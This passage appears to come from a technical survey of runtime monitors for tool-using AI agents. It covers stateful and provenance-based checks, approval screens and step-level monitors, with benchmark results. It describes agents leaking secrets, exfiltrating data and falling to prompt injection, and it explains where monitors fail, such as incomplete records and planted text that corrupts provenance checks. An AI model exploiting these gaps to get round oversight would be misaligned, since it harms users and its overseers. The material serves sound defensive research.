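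If the user approves that request, the auditor gets the rows the user wanted to hold back. Yet nothing in the request looks wrong, since the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

This is a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by looking at the earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues contrast it with a local violation, such as sending the file to a prohibited address, which is evident from the proposed call and its arguments. An approval screen that highlights the recipient would help a reviewer catch the prohibited address but not the problem with `report.csv`.

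A monitor needs less history when it can inspect more of the current action. If it opened `report.csv`, it would find the raw rows and could block the action without knowing how they got there. Inspection works less well when the agent has compressed or reworded the data, or when the data could be harmless. A list of server names might be a made-up example or a company's real inventory, and the list may not show which.

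Some cumulative violations involve amounts rather than files. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. If the cap is $500, a third payment of $200 breaks the rule even though it is identical to the first two. As with the invoices, the earlier steps prove the violation, whereas a monitor that pools many slightly suspicious actions has only weak evidence at each step.

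### The same push, allowed and then forbidden

A check without memory is a fixed rule on single actions. A check with memory also keeps a state, which is a summary of what has happened so far, and updates it after each action:

```
without memory:   verdict   = rule(action)

with memory:      verdict   = rule(state, action)
                  new state = update(state, action)
```

The unit of oversight is one tool call in both cases.

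Suppose the developer of the payment test lets the agent push commits to the team's shared repository, but wants the passwords in `.env` to stay on the machine. The agent may read `.env` and write whatever debugging files it likes. A check with two states can enforce this:

| State | Edit code or run a test | Write a project file derived from `.env` | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | Allow | Allow, and switch to "exposed" | Allow |
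| **Exposed** | Allow | Allow | Block |

The agent pushes its first fix. It then saves a debug log that includes the settings from `.env`, commits everything and tries to push again. The check allows the first push and the log, then blocks the second push.

Both pushes use the same command, `git push`, so a rule that checks each action separately has to block both or allow both. Blocking both stops work the developer permitted, and allowing both leaks the passwords. The rule could forbid the debug log instead, but the developer doesn't object to a log that stays on the machine.

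A check with only two states is still crude, because once it switches to "exposed" it blocks every later push, including those that leave out the log. It also cannot safely switch back to "clean" when the agent deletes the log, since the passwords may remain in the project's history. A finer check would keep a separate label for each file and commit.

Memory can also make a permission narrower. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of allowed tools has to include sending money, which lets the agent send any amount to anyone. With memory, a rule can require the agent to read the transaction history first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear there. In an analysis that assumed an attacker fully controlled the agent, such rules excluded 62–85% of attacks on a benchmark of long tasks,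 about twice as many as lists of allowed tools.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000) drew nearly the same two-state machine in *Enforceable Security Policies*. His version forbade a program to send messages after it had read a file. He studied monitors in general and asked which rules they can enforce if they see only the steps so far and can respond only by halting the program. Such a monitor can't foresee later steps or know what the program would have done in other circumstances.

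He showed that every rule such a monitor can enforce meets three conditions:

- The rule applies to each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair the violation.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens, and if the rule is broken, the bad thing happens at a definite step. The second condition follows from the fact that the monitor can't predict future steps. Even if a later step would correct a violation, the program might stop before reaching it, so the monitor can't wait.

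The rule about `.env` meets all three conditions, because the second push is a definite step at which the bad thing happens. Other access rules based on history also meet them, as Basin and colleagues (2012) note. Schneider's result is therefore encouraging for cumulative violations of this kind. A monitor can catch them by ruling on one tool call at a time, without waiting for the whole trajectory, as long as it keeps the right state.

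The monitor cannot enforce some other reasonable rules. One of Schneider's examples is that a customer who pays must receive the service. A similar rule for coding might be that an agent that turns off a login check for a test must turn it back on. The agent could always do so in the next step, so the monitor can never identify a definite violation. Halting the agent would make things worse by leaving the login check off.

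Ray obtains the same result for agents that use tools. A check that allows or blocks each irreversible action before it runs can't enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A system that could also delay actions could enforce it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrived.

A deadline makes the login rule technically enforceable. If the agent must restore the check within 20 tool calls, the monitor can halt it before it exceeds the limit. Halting the agent satisfies the wording of the rule but leaves the login check off. It can't enforce a deadline in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops. For this reason, Schneider's theorem doesn't cover all safety properties. A review at the end of the task suits the login rule better. The agent has no more steps to take, so the reviewer only has to see whether the login check is on.

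Schneider's result also rules out an exact check on the flow of information. Suppose a script reads the payment key and writes "connection OK" to a file. Whether the file reveals anything about the key depends on what the script would have written with a different key, and the monitor observes only one run. Monitors instead enforce a stricter rule, such as treating everything a script writes after reading a secret as secret. This can stop real leaks, but it also blocks some harmless files.

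### Tracking where a file came from

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that uses a stricter rule of this kind. A trusted recorder, which the agent can't alter, logs the actual arguments and effects of each call, not the agent's account of what it did. The monitor uses this log to build a graph of which files the agent derived or copied from which others, and whom the agent has given access.

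When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the ancestors of every input the recorder observed:

```
ancestors(new file) ⊇ ancestors(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestors(input k)
```

Suppose the agent reads `invoices.csv` and a blank template, writes `draft.csv`, and copies that to `report.csv`. The ancestors of `report.csv` include the invoices, and further copies under other names would keep those ancestors. `report.csv` also inherits the template's ancestors, even if the agent used nothing from the template. This overstates the connection, but it prevents a sensitive source from being left out of the graph.

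Tracing a file back to the raw rows isn't enough to show a violation, because the totals the user wanted to send also come from those rows. The recorder therefore also logs what the agent did with each input, such as selecting rows or adding them up. Before the file is sent, the monitor works out the combined effect of the request and the earlier steps, and compares it with the user's restriction.

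The monitor then returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its record of the file's origins is incomplete. Without this third verdict, it would have to count such a file as allowed, which would let out files of unknown origin, or as a violation, which would mix guesses with real findings. Returning "unknown" lets whoever runs the system decide how to handle these files. In their tests, Hossain and colleagues blocked unknowns along with violations, but they suggest that a product could send unknowns to a person with a note of what is missing.

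### Recall with and without memory

To test the monitor, Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 pairs of office tasks, each with a harmful and a harmless version. They used 12 pairs for development and 24 for testing. Of the 24 harmful test versions, 16 involved cumulative violations and 8 involved local ones. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, acted as the agents.

Without the monitor, the first agent carried out a violation in 52 of 120 harmful runs. When the monitor could block actions, that number fell to six, and for the second agent it fell from 58 to seven. Blocking slightly reduced the number of harmless tasks completed, from 104 to 100 of 120 for the first agent and from 110 to 106 for the second. Checks took a median of 24 milliseconds and did not call a language model. The model-based approver in *Shall We Approve?* took more than a hundred times as long.

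Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations caught | False alarms | Violations carried out by the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| **No ancestry graph** | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
| **No accumulated state** | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| **No comparison with the user's restrictions** | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
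| **Incomplete records** | 51 of 80 | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

When the monitor had no accumulated state, its recall on cumulative violations fell from 86% to 20%. Knowing the user's restrictions mattered almost as much. Without them, the monitor missed most of the violations and raised three times as many false alarms, so general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for knowing what the user forbade. Even the complete monitor was better at catching local violations (38 of 40) than cumulative ones.

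With incomplete records, recall fell to 64%, but the agent carried out only two more violations than before, probably because the third verdict let the monitor block many of the actions it couldn't assess. Completion of harmless tasks also fell, to 76.7%. Blocking actions the monitor can't assess is sensible when the agent is sending customer data, but would be irritating when it is only running tests.

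The difference between 69 and 16 is too large to be due to chance, but the exact recall is less certain than it would be with 80 independent cases. The 80 cases are five scripted variants of each of 16 tasks, and variants of the same task are likely to succeed or fail together. The tasks also come from email, shared documents and purchasing, where each tool has a known effect.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of memoryless check. A language model judged each step of an agent's work without seeing earlier ones, and it caught 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation while flagging 38.2% of the safe ones.

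### Following data through shell commands

Coding agents are harder to track than office agents. Schneider pointed out that a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognizes every way to send one. A coding agent can send one by pushing a commit, publishing a package or making a web request. It can also do any of these through a script, and the command that runs the script may not show it.

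Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, deal with this by running each command provisionally and watching what it does. Their system, mostly the work of researchers at Google DeepMind, goes through these steps:

1. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the real files, so that any changes can still be thrown away, and holds outgoing network requests.
2. It records the command's system calls and translates them into a few basic actions, such as reading, copying and uploading.
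3. It compares those actions with a written policy and the current label of each file.
4. If the policy allows them, it forwards the requests and makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards both.

In their example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, `report.txt`, to an outside site. It then copies a confidential list of servers over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and the copy, but it blocks the second upload because the report has inherited the list's "sensitive" label. The agent can still upload other files because this finer version of the two-state check labels each file separately instead of the whole project.

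Information can also pass through the model. An agent might print a password, then type it into a new file several steps later without copying anything. Tether therefore gives the agent's context, meaning the text the model has read, a label as well. Leaving out some details, and with labels ordered from public to secret, the rules are:

```
copy a to b:       label(b)       = label(a)
agent reads a:     label(context) = higher of label(context), label(a)
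agent writes b:    label(b)       = higher of label(b), label(context)
```

Copying a file doesn't raise the context's label, because the model never sees the contents. If copying raised the label, one harmless backup of a confidential file would restrict everything the agent did afterwards.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding and system administration, some with only an ordinary task and others with a harmful one as well. They ran an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode on the same recordings, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

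| Benchmark and measure | Tether | Auto mode, default rules | Auto mode, Tether's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MonitoringBenchHonest, recall** | 199 of 199 | 173 of 199 | 164 of 199 |
| **MonitoringBenchHonest, false alarms** | 5 of 218 | 77 of 218 | 32 of 218 |
| **LinuxArena, recall** | 145 of 145 | 142 of 145 | 143 of 145 |
| **LinuxArena, false alarms** | 69 of 1,372 | 78 of 1,372 | 23 of 1,372 |

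The perfect recall is less impressive than it looks, because Sistla and colleagues included only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. They excluded runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but not follow. They also excluded harm that doesn't involve a forbidden flow of data, such as a malicious change to a file the agent may edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena can be judged only by understanding the content. Auto mode's classifier can at least attempt those. But auto mode missed attacks inside scripts whose behavior wasn't apparent from the command, and running the command first helps most in those cases.

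Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven from contacting sites that the task description didn't mention. A cautious user might have wanted to hear about some of those. The other 17 illustrate Schneider's point about information. A command that searches a whole disk for a word opens every file, including secret ones. Tether detects that the command opened them but can't determine whether their contents influenced the result, so it treats the agent as having read secrets and blocks later actions.

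Someone also has to decide which files are sensitive and which sites are acceptable. The policy in these tests had 24 rules and many exceptions, and took several rounds to refine. Tracing system calls also slowed the experiments, though Sistla and colleagues expect a faster method to reduce the delay.

The outcome of the payment test would have depended on these labels. If the team had marked `.env` as secret, the policy would have blocked call 6, because it doesn't let secret data into the agent's context. If the team had used the lower label "sensitive", the agent could have read the file but sent the key only to local machines and the app's own services. The payment company is probably one of those services, so call 7 would probably have gone ahead and charged real cards. The harm arose because the key was live, and ancestry tracking only follows where the key came from and where it goes.

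### When the record is missing

A rule that depends on earlier actions can be checked only as reliably as those actions were recorded. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used standard monitoring software to check recorded agent runs against rules such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". The rules covered deletions, payments, exports and similar actions.

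The recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, didn't include any approvals. The software searched each history for an approval, never found one, and so flagged every risky action, as a list of forbidden words would have. It flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, where almost all work involves moving money, it flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

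Commercial coding agents have similar gaps. For example, auto mode's classifier can't detect some cumulative violations because it doesn't receive tool results or read-only lookups. A separate tracker could fill this gap by giving the classifier only a label, such as "derived from a secret", so that the classifier isn't exposed to planted text. The label would have to come from a record that attackers can't write to, since Kekatos and colleagues found that planted text could cause errors in a simple check of where data came from.

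### Showing people the history

If a person makes the decision, the approval screen could show the monitor's record. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, split evenly among four versions of the screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, six of which were violations, so each version received 120 decisions on violations and 120 on harmless requests.

| Screen | What the person sees | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
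|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional prompt** | A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| **Exact action** | The same, plus the tool's exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| **Chronological log** | The same, plus the user's original instructions and every earlier event | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| **Consequence ledger** | The facts in the log, arranged around the result of the action | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

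In the invoice case, the ledger shows the user's restriction verbatim and records that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the request would send it to the auditor. It links this record to the supporting events but doesn't label the request a violation, so the person still has to decide whether the request breaks the restriction.

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from giving people more information. Showing the exact arguments accounted for 11.7 points, and adding the history and original instructions accounted for 10.8. The history and instructions appeared at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. Seeing the instruction "summary totals only" again may have reduced unsafe approvals as much as seeing the list of events.

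Rearranging the same facts accounted for the last 8.3 points, but this gain is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests whether they had the log or the ledger. One sentence about the consequence may be too short when a file's contents have passed through several other files.

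People also rejected slightly more harmless requests as the screens became more detailed, so part of the improvement may come from general suspicion, which was reasonable because half of the requests were harmful. Anthropic's testers, who rarely encountered danger, did far worse. The ledger might also help when danger is rare, but nobody has tested that.

A detailed approval screen also takes longer. At 33 seconds each, 200 approvals would take almost two hours, compared with about 54 minutes for the conventional prompt. The detailed screen makes much more sense for the few actions that send data out or can't be undone than for every test run.

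Automatic blocking may be the better option when the records are complete. The monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations in its own test, while people using the ledger rejected 58 of 80. The two tests used different cases, so the gap is only suggestive, but it supports the division of labor that Hossain and colleagues propose, in which the monitor handles the cases its records can settle and people decide the unknowns.

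### How often it happens in coding work

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest figures for coding agents. It tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic software projects, each in its own sandbox, for a total of 9,308 runs. In 289 tasks, a file or a tool's output contained malicious instructions. Another 186 had no attacker but offered a risky shortcut, such as deleting a cache shared by several projects to free space for one. In the remaining 241, something in the project, such as a note in a README file, showed that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

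Hu and colleagues judged each run after it ended. They first applied fixed rules to detect harmful commands, harmful tool calls and dangerous changes to files, data or access rights. A language model then reviewed the record and could add violations the rules had missed, but not remove any they had found. The rules identified 4,198 of the 6,015 harmful runs, and the model identified the other 1,817.

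The judging model also flagged a run if it classified the harm as coming from a sequence of actions that each looked benign. An automatic check could set the same flag when it found a known pattern, such as reading sensitive data and then sending it out. The flag was set in an average of 21.0% of runs across the tested models, ranging from 5.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 37.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

These percentages exclude 1,162 runs in which the agent achieved nothing useful because it failed or because it refused when a safe way to do the task existed. Hu and colleagues left them out so that a model couldn't look safe by doing nothing. The overall share would be about 19% with those runs included, and about 29% if only harmful runs were counted.

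None of these is the rate for everyday work, because every task contained a hazard. The flag for harmful sequences is also broader than the definition of a cumulative violation. If an agent reads a password file and then uploads it under its original name, the run is flagged, even though the upload command alone would reveal the violation. A check on single calls might therefore catch some of the flagged runs. In a sample of runs, human auditors agreed with 350 of the model's 360 outcome labels, but they did not audit the flag for harmful sequences.

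The study's results don't show whether more capable models cause less of this harm. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the lowest rates, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had about twice the rate of the older DeepSeek-V3 (24.8% against 12.1%), partly because it got further with its tasks. These models are no longer the newest. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tested newer agents on 150 ordinary-looking coding tasks, chosen because an earlier agent had completed them while causing unintended harm. Even the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed fewer than 45% of the tasks without causing that harm, though the benchmark doesn't separate single harmful actions from harmful sequences.

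In SABER, harmful sequences occurred in 32.9% of runs on tasks about unauthorized access, 30.8% of those about outgoing network traffic and 28.1% of those about leaked information, but only 8.1% of those about destroying files. A command that deletes a shared folder is usually dangerous whatever came before it, while an upload may be harmless or serious depending on where the data came from. A team that can track history for only some actions would probably gain most by starting with those that send data out or use credentials.

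## Step-level monitors: choosing when to stop the agent

A monitor that stores the right history still needs a way to determine when to act. Most test sets don't help much with this because they label a whole run as harmful or harmless. Such a label doesn't show when the risk became visible, or the last step at which stopping the agent would have prevented the harm.

*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore marks three steps in each harmful run. The signal is the first step at which someone could see the risk from what has happened so far. The boundary is the step that breaks the rules. The last preventable step is the last one at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. Stopping helps from the signal up to and including the last preventable step.

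Suppose the developer of the payment test has told the agent never to commit passwords:

| Step | Proposed action | Landmark | Result of stopping the agent here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `.env` | None | Permitted work stops for no good reason |
| 2 | Save a debug log with the passwords in the project folder | Signal | The developer may lose a useful log |
| 3 | Commit every changed file | Boundary | The passwords stay out of the project's history |
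| 4 | Run the tests again | None | The developer has to undo one commit on one machine |
| 5 | Push to the shared repository | Last preventable step | Same as step 4 |
| 6 | Open a pull request | Too late | The team has to replace every password |

Stopping the agent at step 1 would prevent this leak but would also interrupt every other task in which an agent reads its settings. At step 2, asking the developer a question would probably be enough. Step 5 is late to stop the agent, but the mistake is still easy to fix. At step 6, the passwords reach a server that colleagues can copy from.

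The interval can also be a single step. *DreamGuard* (2026) targets the "first hazard step", the earliest action that would cause concrete harm if it ran. For the live charges in the payment test, this step is call 7, so a monitor that did not flag call 6 would have only one chance to stop them.

### SafetyDrift: predicting a violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift tries to warn before the agent commits a violation. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five risk levels. For example, an agent that reads customer emails is at "mild", and if it then irreversibly sends something over the network, it moves to "violated". Fixed rules classify about 85% of steps, and a language model classifies the rest.

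The probabilities come from counting how agents moved between levels. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and used 285 of the runs, with 2,375 moves, to estimate the chance of each move:

| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| **Mild** | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
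| **Elevated** | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| **Critical** | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

A run never leaves "violated", because nobody can undo a violation such as a sent email. The model is a Markov chain, so the next level depends only on the current one.

Take an agent that has just reached "mild". The chance of a violation in the next step is 13%. To get the chance within two steps, add the runs that were still mild or had become elevated after the first step and then went wrong:

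```
P(violation within 2 steps) = 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.235
```

Repeating the calculation gives 32% within three steps, 39% within four and 45% within five. Dhodapkar and Pishori get 46.3% within five steps from the unrounded figures. The monitor intervenes if the result exceeds a threshold.

In practice, the monitor uses a separate table for each of four kinds of task, because the average hides large differences between them. Starting from "mild", the five-step risk is 85% in research and communication tasks but under 5% in debugging. The monitor worked best with a threshold of about 40–50%, but at that threshold it would never give advance warning in a debugging task.

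On 72 runs held back for testing, SafetyDrift caught 36 of 38 violations and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs, giving an average of 3.7 steps' warning. A language model that judged each step using the last three actions as context caught 57.9% of violations and flagged 47.1% of safe runs. It caught somewhat more violations than the same model without any history, but also raised more false alarms.

Much of SafetyDrift's accuracy may come from differences in violation rates between types of task. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the first step, and no others, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). This rule would do about as well as the monitor, so the test is weak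 evidence that tracking the agent's state helps.

The labels are also crude because the rules don't check what an email contains. An agent that properly removed the customers' details before sending a summary could still be labeled as having leaked them.

### StepGuard: learning from labeled steps

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, to detect whether the next tool call is unsafe, not to forecast. The model's inputs are the user's request, the available tools and the earlier calls with their results.

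The training data is synthetic. A language model writes a run with one designated unsafe step, then rewrites the run from that step onward in two safe versions. In one, the agent refuses to take the step, and in the other it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. The history before that step is the same in all three runs, so the monitor can tell them apart only by judging the action. A separate harmless run uses the same tools, which discourages the monitor from flagging a tool because of its name.

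Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on 7,000 examples, half of them safe. They first trained it to imitate model answers, then awarded it half a point for each correct verdict and another half if it also named the right source of risk. They gave extra weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the monitor was getting wrong more often.

They then let the monitor block a working agent's calls. TS-Guard is an earlier monitor that also judges single steps. AgentDyn and AgentDojo test agents against prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests them against malicious user requests.

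| Benchmark and measure | No monitor | TS-Guard | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded** | 25.1% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| **AgentDojo, harmless tasks completed** | 89.7% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| **AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded** | 21.2% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| **AgentDyn, harmless tasks completed** | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| **AgentHarm, malicious-action score** | 22.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
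| **AgentHarm, harmless tasks completed** | 70.9% | 58.4% | 52.8% |

StepGuard stopped more harm than TS-Guard on all three benchmarks, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks with it on all three. That is a good trade on AgentDojo. On AgentHarm, the agent completed a quarter fewer harmless tasks than it did without a monitor.

Zheng and colleagues also had people check 100 recorded runs from an unrelated source. On these, StepGuard had 88% recall and a 24% false alarm rate, though it judged complete runs rather than single steps. They also found that 134 of its 307 false alarms on other benchmarks were harmless uses of sensitive tools. Such false alarms could be a nuisance in coding work, which is mostly running shell commands and changing files.

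### StepSafe: learning when to step in

StepGuard's labels mark an action as safe or unsafe, but they don't distinguish a routine step from one where a question could head off trouble. StepSafe, the monitor that Gu and colleagues built, can answer "continue", "ask" or "stop", and its training score depends on the stage the run has reached. For the leaked passwords, the scores would be:

| Step | Continue | Ask | Stop |
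|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Read `.env`** | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **2. Save the debug log (signal)** | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| **3. Commit (boundary)** | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **4. Run the tests** | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| **5. Push (last preventable step)** | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Training samples several answers from the monitor at each step and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. If five of eight answers at step 2 are "continue", two are "ask" and one is "stop", the seven answers other than a given "ask" average −0.5. That "ask" scores 1.5 points above their average, so training makes it more likely. A single score for the whole run would work less well, because it would penalize a correct "continue" at step 1 whenever the monitor later missed the push at step 5.

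Safe steps have no violation to explain, so Gu and colleagues added another source of feedback. When the monitor keeps raising the same kind of false alarm, it writes a rule about when such an action is harmless. The rule stays only if it marks as harmless at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the known violations tested against it. On 327 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless run of the same task, this feedback raised the share of pairs the monitor judged correctly from 68.2% to 75.5%.

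The monitor reads the task, the access policy, the earlier steps and the proposed action. It trained on 3,184 runs with 22,000 labeled steps, and the tests used 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks:

| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Harmless runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| **StepSafe, 4 billion parameters** | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| **StepSafe, 8 billion parameters** | 21.7% | 74.8% |
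| **StepGuard** | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| **AgentDoG, built to judge whole runs** | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 18.0% | 82.5% |

The smaller StepSafe beats StepGuard on both measures. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model given only a prompt, beats both versions of StepSafe on both measures. The main advantages of the specialized monitor are therefore that it is small and open.

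StepGuard's accuracy also depends on how often it judges a run. On a benchmark of security cases, Zheng and colleagues reported 88.6% accuracy when it judged each run once, at the end. Gu and colleagues measured 81.0% when it judged every step and a single alarm flagged the run. Judging every step gives StepGuard more chances to raise a false alarm, which probably explains part of the gap.

In the table's middle column, an alarm counts as a success however early it comes, which is why a monitor that flags most runs scores so well. Gu and colleagues therefore also recorded when the first alarm came. In harmful runs, the smaller StepSafe first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of cases, one step before it in 29.4%, and two or more steps before it in 19.5%. It intervened too late or not at all in 21.3%. Some of the early alarms may have been justified, since the signal can come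 well before the harm.

It is hard to be sure, because people disagree about where the signal is. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators with the same instructions agreed on where to intervene only slightly more often than chance, and they showed no agreement on what kind of intervention to make. The half-point difference between asking and stopping at step 2 therefore looks rather arbitrary. Gu and colleagues accept that the start of the interval is subjective, and they measure timing from the last preventable step because the irreversible action determines that step. But their training still uses all three landmarks, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, placed them.

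### Inspecting every few steps

A simpler approach is to inspect the agent every few steps, which also reduces the number of inspections. If stopping the agent would still help for *w* steps, and the monitor inspects every *k* steps from a random starting point, the chance that an inspection comes in time is *w*/*k*, up to a maximum of 1, though that inspection may still miss the problem. In the leaked-password example, stopping helps for four steps, so inspecting every five steps gives an 80% chance of inspecting in time. For a harmful call with no earlier warning, stopping helps for only one step, so the chance is 20%.

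*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the interval between inspections should change during a task. Its monitor first inspects a coding agent at step 5, before the proposed action runs. If the work looks healthy, the monitor gives some advice, lets the action run and lengthens the interval by two steps, up to a limit of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the action, tells the agent to try again and resets the interval to five steps.

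They ran it on 300 bug-fixing tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the monitor:

| Monitor | Bugs fixed | Inspections per task |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 17.0% | 0 |
| **Every 5 steps, advice only** | 34.0% | 10.1 |
| **Every 5 steps, advice or replacement** | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| **Changing interval, advice or replacement (Cadence)** | 42.3% | 5.9 |
| **Every 3 steps, advice or replacement** | 45.7% | 12.5 |

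Most of the improvement over ordinary fixed inspection seems to come from being able to discard a bad action. The changing interval mainly reduces the number of inspections. Checking every three steps fixed slightly more bugs than Cadence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The schedule would be a poor choice for safety because it inspects less often when the agent is progressing well, as it was in the payment test when it found the live key. Cadence would have inspected call 5, probably found no problem, and waited until call 12, by which time the charges would have gone through. Such gaps matter less in bug fixing, where an agent can repair a bad edit later. Of the 284 failures that Wang and colleagues analyzed, 23 came from short tasks that ended before the first inspection.

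### Rules that call for advice

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, which checks every step the agent takes against fixed rules. The rules detect ten kinds of drift, such as submitting a fix without testing it, repeating an action in a loop or spending more than seven steps on the same phase of the work. The checks take a few milliseconds. When a rule detects drift, LivePlan gives the agent advice, either a standard message or a recommendation from a stronger model. If the drift is serious, such as skipping the tests, LivePlan also blocks the action.

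Liu and colleagues compared this with asking the stronger model for advice every five steps, on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro:

| Agent's model | No monitor | Advice every 5 steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| **MiniMax-M2.5** | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The regular advice also did more damage. Across the three models, agents that received it failed 44 times on tasks they had solved without a monitor, compared with 11 times with LivePlan. Agents vary from run to run, so the monitor didn't cause all of these failures, but Liu and colleagues also found cases in which the adviser misjudged a sound run and misdirected the agent. The same is probably true of safety monitors, since an unnecessary intervention can spoil good work as well as delay it.

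LivePlan's rules don't carry over to safety monitoring, because an agent can leak passwords without looping, stalling or skipping a test, and it can loop without doing harm. LivePlan also lets a blocked action through after five blocks in a row so that the agent doesn't get stuck, which is sensible for an untested fix but not for a push that contains passwords. A safety monitor could use the same structure with other rules, such as calling a stronger model whenever an agent that has read a secret proposes a network request.

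Fixed rules also miss mistakes in reasoning. When Wang and colleagues ran LivePlan on their own tasks, 152 failed, and LivePlan never intervened in 35 of those, typically because the agent was steadily fixing the wrong code or only part of the problem. A safety rule could have the same weakness if the harm depended on what a command meant.

### Short runs, few of them coding

The experiments that measured harm included little coding, and the ones on coding agents didn't measure harm.

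| Monitor | Length of runs | Coding tasks | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SafetyDrift** | 8.3 steps on average | 67 of 357 runs, two with violations | Yes |
| **StepGuard** | About four checked calls per AgentDojo task | Some GitHub tasks in AgentDyn | Yes |
| **StepSafe** | About seven labeled steps per training run | 32 of 512 specially written pairs were about software | Yes |
| **Cadence** | 46 steps on average with one of its two agents | All | No |
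| **LivePlan** | 24 to 58 steps on average | All | No |

False alarms accumulate over longer runs, as they do in auto mode. The smaller StepSafe flagged 20% of harmless runs. If those runs had about seven steps, like the ones in its training data, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 79% of harmless runs with 49 steps. The real figure could be much lower, but a monitor that seems tolerable on short tasks could still interrupt most long ones. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains the monitor to control false alarms instead of relying only on a threshold set afterwards.

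StepSafe's tests also replayed recorded runs, so the agent couldn't answer a question or find another way after a block. A harmless run that was left alone therefore can't be counted as a finished task. StepGuard supervised a working agent, but only one, built on a 35-billion-parameter model. SafetyDrift's results come almost entirely from Claude Sonnet, with 19 runs on the smaller Claude Haiku.

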